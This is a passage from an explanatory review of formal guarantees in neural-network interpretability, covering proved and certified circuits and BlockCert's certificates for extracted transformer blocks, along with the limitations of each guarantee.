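The tested circuits took under a second to find, but most of them stop matching the network somewhere in the region. Three images are a very light test, though, and a search that sampled many nearby images would probably have done better. The proved circuits are only slightly larger, and by construction they match the network everywhere in the region.

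These regions are tiny, and enlarging them can make the circuit almost as large as the network. For the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters, the results in the table cover changes of up to 0.01 in each pixel value. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05, the proved circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 units. The guarantee is also weaker than full output agreement. For the three classifiers, it limits the difference only in the right answer's logit, so another answer could still score highest in the circuit but not in the network.

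Hadad and colleagues offer a second guarantee, which covers the values that replace removed components. Researchers often use zeros or averages, and a circuit that works with one choice may fail with another. The verifier can instead check the circuit against every combination of values that the removed components would take on inputs from a given region. Between a third and two-thirds of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter check, depending on the network and the method. Somani's necessity results use only zeros, so they might change with other values.

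They also show why necessity doesn't make a circuit minimal. In one of their examples, a network must output the bit x₂ by combining its components' outputs with exclusive-or. One component outputs x₂, and two others each output x₁. The circuit containing all three is correct because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any single component breaks it, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that works. Somani's necessity check has the same limitation because it cuts only one connection at a time.

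The circuit found can also depend on which examples a researcher uses. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears often enough. They can then guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number of examples wouldn't change which components they keep. They applied this to GPT-2 Small and to larger image networks than those of Hadad and colleagues. The guarantee is about the stability of the search, so it doesn't show that the circuit matches the network on any particular input.

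### Certificates for copied blocks

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with much larger models, including the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama and three blocks of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A block is one transformer layer, including its attention and MLP. BlockCert extracts a block into a separate format and issues a certificate that records how closely the extracted block reproduces the original on certain prompts. Anyone with the files can rerun the comparison.

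The certificates cover only the prompts that Andric ran: two for GPT-2 Small, and sets of four and ten for TinyLlama. The set of ten contains 251 tokens. The policy also requires a block to match closely on only 94% of tokens to pass.

Extraction here means copying the original weights without simplifying them, so any differences come from rounding and other numerical details. Unsurprisingly, a TinyLlama assembled entirely from extracted blocks predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. This is useful evidence that the copy works, but it doesn't explain what the blocks compute. Andric acknowledges that interpreting the weights is a separate task.

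Andric also proved a theorem in Lean about how errors in separate blocks add up. Suppose the extracted version of block i is never off by more than εᵢ, and block j never magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than a factor of Lⱼ. The error in the whole model is then at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the Lⱼ of every later block.

The theorem is valid, but it requires these limits to hold for every input. The certificates give only the largest error on the tested prompts, so the theorem's conclusion remains unproved for TinyLlama. Even if the limits did hold for every input, the bound would be too large to be useful. The magnification factors for the five blocks Andric analysed ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. With a factor of 200,000, an error of 0.002 in one block could grow to 400 after the next block and 80 million after another. If all 22 blocks are similar,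 the bound for the whole model exceeds 10¹⁰⁰, while the largest error Andric observed was about 2.13.
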